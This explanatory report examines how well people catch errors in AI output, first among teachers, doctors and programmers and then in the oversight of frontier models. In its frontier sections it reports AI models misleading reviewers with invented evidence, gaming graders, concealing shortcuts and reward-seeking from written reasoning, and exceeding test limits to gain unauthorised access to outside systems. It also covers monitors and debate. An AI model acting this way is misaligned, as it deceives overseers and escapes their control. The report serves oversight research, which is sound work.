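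Giving reviewers more time per case may matter as much as giving them breaks. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, found no sign that time pressure made people follow wrong AI advice more often, though it had too few cases to rule this out. Time pressure does seem to have pulled their answers further towards the wrong advice. For chat tutors, the obvious thing to limit is the number of open chats, since the LearnLM simulation found how many chats a tutor could handle without keeping students waiting, not how many they could check properly.

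A much less expensive arrangement is to make corrections easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. Many grading screens have this problem because a teacher can approve a mark with one click, but to change it must type a new mark and perhaps a reason. If the box for the mark started empty, approving and correcting would take the same effort.

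### Telling reviewers what they missed

Reviewers can't learn from errors they never hear about. Seeded errors solve this because the software has the right answer stored and can show it as soon as the teacher approves the wrong one. A second read can also show teachers the real errors they missed, but only days or weeks later, when they may not remember the case.

English exam boards report the results and act on them. If an examiner's mark on a seed is too far from the agreed mark, the board may pause the examiner's work, retrain them, and check the marking they have already done. Schools could easily overlook the last step, but a teacher who misses several seeded errors in a week has probably also approved real errors that students have already received.

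Feedback can also do harm. In laboratory searches, constantly being told that nothing was wrong seems to have made people more reluctant to report rare targets. A school should therefore tell teachers when they miss an error or wrongly change a correct draft, but not congratulate them every time they approve a correct one.

Buser and colleagues warn that airport screeners who encounter only fake threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no fake. A teacher might similarly check less carefully after finding the week's seeded error. Varying the number of seeded errors and telling teachers about real errors found in second reads would give them a reason to keep looking.

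## Do reviewers of deployed AI assistants behave like teachers?

Like teachers, doctors and programmers miss many of the errors that researchers plant in AI output, even in their own field. In one large test, people supervising a coding agent also missed more errors as a session went on. No classroom study has measured such a decline. But doctors ignore most of the AI drafts in their real inboxes, and programmers who approve nearly every command reject more than a third of plans.

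### Doctors who edited a draft and left the error in

Many hospitals let patients write to their doctor through a secure website, and some now use a language model to draft the replies. The doctor edits the draft or sends it unchanged, much as the tutors did with LearnLM's messages.

Biro and colleagues tested this arrangement in a 2025 simulation. Twenty primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites reviewed draft replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors as a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, missed signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

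PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the 20 doctors missed, on average, two-thirds of the four errors. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Fifteen missed the omission concerning the child's emergency, which suggests that it was only slightly harder to notice than a misspelled drug name.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft without correcting the error. Someone measuring only how often doctors sent drafts unedited would have counted these doctors as attentive.

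Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. That may be part of it, but the session had only 18 messages, and four of the drafts had errors, which is a high rate. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and they may well have trusted it before they started. All of them worked from drafts, so we can't tell how many would have recognised the child's emergency if they had written the reply themselves.

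### Why approval rates in medicine vary so much

In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye surgeons in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons could edit an AI draft directly, they left 76.4% of the drafts unchanged, close to the 74.4% for LearnLM's tutors and 77.8% for the teachers using Tutoria. The match is partly luck, since the same surgeons left only 64.6% unchanged when they had to tell the AI what to change instead of typing the changes themselves.

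The surgeons seem to have read the drafts they left alone. They spent 28 seconds on the average draft and 50 seconds on those they edited, which implies about 21 seconds for each of the others, long enough to read about 60 words. When they edited, they mostly cut unnecessary detail, but they also fixed factual mistakes, such as a claim to patients that surgeons don't put a needle in the eye.

They also approved advice they disagreed with. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but approved a draft that said one week because it was "not completely wrong". Surgeons differ on such details, so this may have done no harm. But it shows that a reviewer can read a draft, disagree with it and approve it anyway, as a teacher might with a mark that is slightly too low.

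Doctors use far fewer drafts in real inboxes. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 health professionals in New York used 19.4% of them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live trials, and clinicians nearly always had to edit drafts before sending them. Doctors can ignore a draft and write a short reply themselves, whereas participants in most experiments have to deal with every draft. Doctors' low rate of use therefore doesn't show that they check more carefully than teachers.

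*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) looked at which drafts doctors at Stanford chose. In a sample of 1,570 messages, the doctors used 132 drafts, or 8%. An AI checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so they tended to pick better drafts.

The doctors discarded 92% of all drafts, and those drafts contained 989 of the 1,025 errors, or 96%. Discarding the same number at random would have removed about 92% of the errors, so the doctors' choices did only slightly better than chance. The checker examined the AI's drafts, not the final replies, so the figures don't show how many errors the doctors fixed before sending.

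The drafts that doctors used had fewer obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's name, but relatively more subtle ones, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care. We would expect this if reviewers mainly notice what looks wrong. The evidence is thin, though, because the largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, or at most one or two of 132 drafts, and the AI checker's labels fully matched a doctor's on only half of the test messages.

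### What experience adds

Experienced radiologists resist wrong suggestions better than novices do, though not well. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

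| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A suggested category is the closest medical equivalent of a suggested grade, and it seems to have strongly influenced readers' judgements. The table compares readings made with right and wrong suggestions, not with unaided readings, so some of the gap is due to right suggestions helping readers.

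The tutors who judged GPT-4's verdicts on praise caught more errors than the public only because they disagreed with its verdicts more often, whether those were right or wrong. The very experienced radiologists did much better than novices when the suggestion was wrong and no worse when it was right, so they were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. This supports the idea that expertise helps when reviewers can judge the work independently. Even so, these radiologists were wrong more than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

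An error that contradicts the facts of a case may be easier to catch. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed them, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This is only one error, but it was obvious, like the AI's mark of 20 on a ten-point assignment.

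### Programmers who approve 97% of commands

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands, for example to install a program or delete a file. Many agents ask the user's permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

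Most of these commands are routine, so the 97% doesn't show that users have stopped reading. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, so they haven't simply got used to saying yes. A plan is written in ordinary language, and users usually have an opinion about what the agent intends to do. A command can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

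Anthropic also measured how often people catch a planted error. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

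This is the most direct evidence that people check AI actions less as they approve more of them. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Testers who reached 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start. The testers also had no files of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have cared less than someone whose company's database was at risk.

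Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The automatic check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. In Anthropic's earlier post, the check missed 17% of real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, but there were only 52 such cases. The company said the check was no substitute for careful human review of important systems.

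The two checks tended to fail on the same commands. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the automatic check caught, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If a school uses software to flag wrong drafts and a teacher to catch the rest, the teacher will probably tend to miss the same drafts as the software.

### When users stop approving and start interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer steps by hand but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

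Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent takes 40 steps. A user who approves each step must judge 40 commands, most of which look harmless on their own. A user who lets the agent run and watches its progress can see that it is working on the wrong file and stop it, saving their attention for the correction that matters.

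The rise in interruptions suggests that some experienced users are still watching, but it doesn't show that they watch as closely as before. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing permission, but once approval is automatic, the only way to stop it is to interrupt. Interruptions could therefore rise even if attention fell. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have worked differently from the start.

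Many interruptions aren't corrections. Users gave the agent missing technical information or corrected it in 32% of them, but in 17% they stopped it because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. Like a teacher's edit rate, the interruption rate doesn't show how many errors went unnoticed. To test whether watching works, researchers could plant a harmful action in sessions that run without approval and count how many users stop the agent in time. Anthropic's seeded test covered only permission requests.

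Watching also depends on being able to undo mistakes. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface were irreversible. A teacher could supervise an AI grader similarly, by letting it mark the whole class's work and correcting any mistakes before releasing the marks. With a live chat tutor, the student has usually read the wrong explanation by the time the teacher intervenes.

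Some users have stopped supervising individual actions without adopting another way of checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents' mishaps with files. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the permission request didn't make clear what the command would do. The reports include only mishaps that people noticed and reported, so they can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that people may approve repeatedly out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, which is a reason not to treat approvals as a sign of trust.

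### Twice as much code and no more reversals

Programmers also review the code that agents write. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether people who read an agent's code carefully also check the actions it asks to take closely. Code review usually comes later, when a programmer proposes a set of changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code.

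He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had ordered them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, they had done so. The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, and the average reviewer's load doubled.

| | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
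| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without a comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more work. If they had examined the additional code as closely as before, they would probably have found more to comment on. Still, an approval without a comment doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because good code may need no comment.

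Trust in AI doesn't explain the decline very well. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to completion. Reviewers were giving AI code slightly more scrutiny, and the company later chose to let software approve some changes without human review. A school could cause the same decline by doubling the number of AI drafts without adding staff, even if no teacher became complacent.

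The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers usually reverse a change when it breaks something important soon after release. It is much weaker evidence of how well reviewers were checking. Suppose a share p of changes contains an error, review catches a share c of those, people later notice a share n of the errors it misses, and they undo the whole change in a share u of those cases. The reversal rate is then p(1 − c)nu.

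For example, suppose 10% of changes contain an error, review catches half of these, people later notice 40% of the rest, and developers undo half of the ones noticed. Developers then reverse 1% of changes (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.50). If review catches only 20% and people notice only 25% of the rest, perhaps because fewer colleagues have read the code, developers still reverse 1% (0.10 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50), but 60% more errors reach the product. The reversal rate could also stay flat because AI made fewer mistakes while human reviewers caught a smaller share.

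Developers often repair a mistake with a new change instead of undoing the old one, and they may not discover a security hole or badly organised code for years. He and colleagues estimate that AI use increased bug fixes per developer 2.6 times and all pull requests 1.8 times. They couldn't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. It is mildly reassuring that, in the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a fix than with a new feature.

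Open-source projects, where anyone can read the code, show a similar overall trend but large differences between people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed traceably AI-written changes less often than other changes, typically by 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor, so a few very productive contributors probably caused most of it. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), most AI-assisted changes closed without any explicit review, and those from contributors with little ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. This is a poor use of reviewers' time, because newcomers are less likely to know when the AI has misunderstood the project.

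### Which classroom findings recur

These reviewers differ from teachers in what they know and in what happens to the errors they miss.

| Reviewer | What the research measured | Expertise | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors revising LearnLM's messages | Approval rate | Qualified teachers | Tutors flag errors in drafts they changed |
| Greek teachers correcting a grade | Size of the error left, which limits the catch rate | Teachers in their own subject | Researchers set the error |
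| Doctors in the simulated inbox | Catch rate and approval of faulty drafts | Qualified doctors | Researchers planted errors; in practice, a patient gets worse or another clinician notices |
| Doctors in real inboxes | Use of drafts | Doctors and other health professionals | As above, or an audit finds them |
| Users of coding agents | Approval rate and, in a test, catch rate | Varies in daily use; professional testers in the test | Researchers planted errors; in practice, files disappear or systems fail |
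| Code reviewers | Review, comment and reversal rates | Professional developers | Tests fail, users complain or colleagues find a fault |

Like teachers, reviewers in medicine and coding catch a low share of AI errors, and editing a draft is only weakly linked to correcting it. The catch rates aren't comparable across professions, because a dangerous command, a missed emergency and a wrong grade aren't equally hard to spot. Individual reviewers also differ widely, as teachers do. One doctor in 20 caught every planted error, and a minority of the teachers using Tutoria made most of the edits.

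Research outside schools also fills two gaps in the classroom evidence. The coding test suggests that checking declines within a session, and He and colleagues show what happens over many months when work grows faster than the number of reviewers. No comparable study has followed teachers for that long, but neither result depends on anything specific to programming.

None of these studies of doctors and programmers attributed the same error to an AI and to a colleague, as the Greek experiment did. Nor did they test whether reviewers correct less when an error favours the recipient, as the Greek teachers did with generous grades. They also studied only the professionals, not the people who receive the output. Sharma and colleagues cite evidence that patients trust AI answers less when no doctor has validated them, but that doesn't show whether patients stop checking answers a doctor has validated.

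Bad code often fails a test or breaks a product, so somebody may find an error even if the reviewer missed it. Schools should not assume they have the same safeguard, because a student who learns a wrong definition may not discover it until an exam. A low number of complaints is therefore even weaker evidence of how well teachers check answers than a flat reversal rate is of how well a software company reviews code.

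## Where does classroom checking differ from oversight of frontier models?

People who oversee frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, presumably get tired and anchor on the AI's suggestions much as teachers do. But they often can't work out the right answer themselves, and the models they check may have learned from earlier reviewers which errors people miss. Catch rates measured in classrooms are therefore a poor guide to how many of a frontier model's errors people would catch. In mathematics, though, some differences make the frontier reviewer's job easier.

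### Checking an answer that nobody knew

A teacher who reviews a draft about the median already knows how to find one. A mathematician who reviews an AI's solution to an open problem has no known answer to compare it with, but can often still check it. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The question had been open for 80 years, but nine outside mathematicians were able to verify the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

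Some results are far easier to check than to find. According to the Jacobian conjecture, any polynomial map that passes a certain test can be reversed. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable disproved this for three or more dimensions. A checker only has to confirm by calculation that the map passes the test and sends two different inputs to the same output. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the example was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

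Software can also do much of the checking. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, reports that the result was formalised in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Lean checks the thousandth step as strictly as the first, whereas a person might tire. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, because Lean would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement, such as one about the mean when the question was about the median.

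Specialists can also check an AI's work by rewriting it. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the cheapest set of links that connects a network, and wrote that an AI had generated the main ideas. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes the three researchers' part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the AI's work. A reviewer has to follow a proof to simplify it, whereas a teacher can approve a draft without reading it.

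A reviewer's lack of knowledge is less of a handicap in mathematics than it first appears, but a teacher marking an essay has no tool as reliable as the proof checker Lean. Some programming work is also easy to verify. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found in its June 2026 progress report that where progress is easy to check, AI agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks (METR, 2026).

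Many questions about frontier models can't be checked this way. A reviewer may have to judge whether a research plan is sound or whether a model would behave well in an untested situation. Here the reviewer may be more like a student using a chat tutor than a teacher, because neither the reviewer nor the student could have produced the answer alone. The learners who used the faulty statistics chatbot missed most of its errors. Frontier reviewers know much more about their subject than those learners did, but their questions are also harder.

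### Helping people judge what they can't judge alone

Scalable oversight is research on helping people supervise AI systems whose work they couldn't judge unaided. One proposal is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Researchers hope each model will point out the other's mistakes, so the person doesn't have to find them all.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether reading a debate between AI models helps people correct their judgments. The five experiments involved 507 people and covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, and then chose again.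 Each copy took three turns, with a limit of about 100 words per turn.

| What the judge read | Right answers before | Right answers after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two models | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Arguments from a single model | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after the debate was statistically significant, but it probably overstates how much the arguments helped. Random guessing between two statements is right half the time, so even a debate that confused people into guessing would have raised accuracy from 41% towards 50%. The final scores are a fairer comparison. They differ by nine percentage points, but the percentages are consistent with groups of only 92 and 80 people, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

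Combining several judges' weighted votes raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Judges also did somewhat better on related questions that the debate hadn't covered, but that improvement was well within chance. Among weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a decline that narrowly missed statistical significance. Carro and colleagues take these mixed results as a reason to doubt oversight that leaves people out.

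Debate may also become less useful as the gap in ability grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research comparing several ways of overseeing a stronger system. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill, but every method succeeded less often as that system became stronger.

A debate about how to find a median might help a student, but not a teacher who already knows how. A chat tutor resembles the single model in Carro and colleagues' experiment, since the student hears one confident argument and has little to test it against. A second AI arguing for a different answer could at least show the student that there is something to check, though the experiment didn't test students or teaching.

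### Models trained on people's approval

A teacher's approval of a draft normally affects only that draft. Companies also use people's judgements to train models, which changes what later reviewers see. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's replies, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the company trains the model to write replies that the program scores highly. If raters tend to rate a certain kind of wrong answer highly, training rewards the model for producing it.

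*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training two small models on human feedback made their errors harder for people to catch. In one task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, judged a model's answers to questions about a long passage. After training, the reviewers approved the model's answers more often, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, reviewers caught 59% of the errors before training and 35% after.

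Although nobody had told the model to mislead anyone, it learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue. In a second task, the researchers rewarded programs for passing two simple tests, because reviewers in a pilot had mostly written simple tests. The trained model's programs were harder to read and passed reviewers' tests despite being partly wrong. Reviewers accepted wrong programs 18 percentage points more often after the training.

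The time limits probably worsened the first result by making reviewers easier to mislead. Reviewers had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 3,800 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. They had to rely on the model's argument, as an overworked teacher might.

More recent research suggests that a model can learn to do what the grader rewards even when its developers want something else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run. The grader was an automated process that scored the model's work. A model that aims for a high score and one that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so the researchers had to find a way to tell the two apart.

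The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty |
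|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The invented documents changed the later version's behaviour by 78 percentage points and the earlier version's by 16. These versions had no safety training, and the trend appeared on only some tasks, so the figures don't describe the models that people use. Still, they show that a model can look honest because it expects honesty to score well, and a reviewer who sees only the honest behaviour can't tell whether that is the reason.

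This difference makes checking harder for reviewers of frontier models, but it may already affect tutoring too. Google lists human preference data among the material it used to train Gemini 2.5 Pro after its initial training. A tutor built on a general model like this could inherit its tendency to give persuasive answers. None of the classroom studies trained a tutor on teachers' approvals and then tested whether teachers caught fewer of its errors, so nobody knows how large the effect would be.

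Training a model on a teacher's approvals could lower the share of its errors that the teacher catches, even if the model never became more persuasive. Suppose a teacher catches 90% of obvious errors and 20% of subtle ones. Training on that teacher's decisions would remove mostly obvious errors, so a larger share of the remaining errors would be subtle ones, which the teacher usually misses.

| Per 1,000 drafts | Before training | After training |
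|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 20 | 2 |
| Subtle errors | 20 | 16 |
| Errors that the teacher catches | 22 | 5 |
| Catch rate | 55% | 28% |
| Errors that reach students | 18 | 13 |

The teacher is as careful as before, and students receive fewer wrong drafts. But the catch rate has halved, and a school that kept testing the teacher with last year's seeded errors wouldn't notice. If training also made the subtle errors more convincing, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment, more of them could reach students.

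Most of the teachers' edits concern style, so training a tutor on them would probably teach it mainly about style. Training it on students' ratings would be riskier, because students catch fewer errors than teachers and those who enjoy a clear but wrong explanation have no reason to mark it down.

### What written reasoning adds

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and reviewers can read it. If a model is told to fix a program, for example, its reasoning might reveal a plan to change the test the program keeps failing instead of fixing the program. Reviewers therefore have an advantage over a teacher who sees only a finished draft, but only as long as the model keeps writing such plans down.

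*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who relied on the reasoning alone would have thought the problem had shrunk much more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

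Anthropic, like Google, has exposed a model's written reasoning to grading pressure. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists this among the disclosures in Anthropic's August 2026 report.

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete. In Højmark and colleagues' tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but chose actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts the model acted to please the grader without writing about it.

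Teachers sometimes see a written reason beside an AI's grade, but this is weaker evidence because the software writes it for the reader. The tutors who saw such reasons accepted more of the AI's wrong verdicts. Schools could also repeat Google's accident on a small scale. If a company marked down every explanation that mentioned an essay's length, its grader might stop mentioning length but still reward it. A teacher could test for this by giving the grader a padded version of the same essay to see whether length affects the mark, whatever the explanation says.

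### Reversing mistakes and finding them later

A school can hold back AI grades until someone has reviewed them, and it can usually correct a wrong grade afterwards. Some frontier models act on outside systems, where a correction may come too late. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs of a government security test, a Claude model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, which makes sense because reviewers who miss a problem can correct it later only if it is reversible.

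Classroom checking and oversight of frontier models differ less than it sounds in whether mistakes can be undone. Some mistakes in schools are permanent, even though most of what coding agents do can be reversed. For example, a student who loses a university place because of a wrong grade may get the grade corrected months after someone else has taken the place.

Random checks are also less useful when a single action can cause irreversible harm. A school can get a good estimate of how often its grader is wrong by re-marking a random 10% of essays. But if a frontier model takes a million actions and only one is harmful, checking a random 10% of them has a 90% chance of missing it.

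An AI grader and a frontier model can both repeat one mistake across thousands of users, whereas a teacher's misunderstanding normally stays within a few classes. Shared mistakes do more damage, but they also form a pattern that reviewers can look for. Comparing averages revealed that one AI grader was slightly too generous, and reviewers of frontier models can similarly use a common cause to find related failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened in tests built by one partner and mistakenly connected to the internet, so Anthropic could search for other cases by looking for signs of internet access.

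Anthropic also had far more to review than a teacher does. It first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set that also had internet access. The company found that set in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and one of them contained the fourth incident. It then ran a simple scan on about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. The wider search found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

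A person who spent 20 seconds on each of those 9.2 million transcripts would need about 51,000 hours, or nearly 30 working years. At this scale, people mainly oversee the software that does the checking. They still need to read the cases it sends them attentively, but a badly designed filter can leave out more problems than a tired reader would miss, as the Massachusetts essay scores showed. Using one Claude model to check another is also risky because related models may share blind spots, as the models that marked psychology essays did.

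Students have later checks that don't depend on the tutor. An exam may expose a wrong definition, and a family can appeal against a grade. For frontier models, the nearest equivalent is experience after release. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February claim that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field.

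Evidence from past use is helpful when problems appear gradually and people report them, but it can't prevent a disaster that happens the first time something goes wrong. It is also weaker for a model that behaves well because it expects to be graded, since Højmark and colleagues argue that this good behaviour may not last without oversight. Ordinary tutoring software may be wrong for years without anyone noticing, but there is little reason to expect it to behave differently once checking stops.

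### What outside reviewers could establish

Anthropic argued in its Risk Report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers hadn't intended. METR published its assessment of this argument in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July, but they based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

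The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it redacted nothing. The reviewers were like a second marker who sees the first marker's notes but not the essay. That marker can spot conclusions the notes don't support, but can't grade the essay with much confidence.

Outside reviewers can still find faults this way. When METR reviewed the February report, it noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In October, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

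Better access helps evaluators, but the evidence can still be hard to interpret and hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. The redactions covered most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily repeat METR's reasoning.

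METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Two markers can also disagree about an essay, but an exam board can settle the mark by calling in a senior examiner. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the companies' own tests.

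Without agreed answers, nobody can calculate what share of real problems METR or Anthropic catches. Researchers can partly make up for this by deliberately giving a model a flaw and testing whether a method detects it, much as an exam board checks its markers with essays whose marks are already known. Højmark and colleagues tried their method on an open model that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model, so the method detected the flaw.

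Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that had almost perfectly identified models with deliberately planted bad behaviour, but it did no better than chance at finding misleading answers that had emerged from ordinary training. To a lesser degree, airport screeners also catch a larger share of fake threats than of real ones.

### Which classroom findings carry over

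The best argument for applying lessons from classrooms to frontier models is that people do the checking in both cases, and their attention is limited. Reviewers don't become more alert because a model is more advanced, and serious errors may be so rare that reviewers stop expecting them. Doctors, radiologists and programmers also miss errors in AI output, although their work has little in common with marking.

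Anthropic lists reviews of code changes among its safeguards, but when the workload of code reviewers at another company doubled, they commented no more than before. If people do the reviewing at a frontier company, there is no obvious reason they would respond differently. The company can limit each reviewer's load or let software do part of the work, but it shouldn't assume that the same staff can examine twice as much code equally well.

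Anchoring may also affect outside evaluators. An evaluator who starts with a company's report that the risk is low is like a teacher who has seen a suggested grade. METR agreed with that conclusion in its reviews of both the February and August reports, but it gave its own reasons and criticised the company's, so its agreement isn't evidence of anchoring. Evaluators could still guard against anchoring with little effort by writing down their own estimate before they read the company's.

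| Inference from the classroom | Does it hold for frontier models? |
|---|---|
| A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers catch errors | Yes, because the same arithmetic applies |
| Reviewers look less closely when they have more to read | Probably, wherever people read the work themselves |
| Judging first protects reviewers from anchoring | Only when they can form a useful judgement without the AI |
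| A reviewer's past catch rate predicts the next one | Not safely, if companies have trained the model on reviewers' approval |
| A random sample shows how serious the errors are | For common errors, but not for a rare catastrophe |
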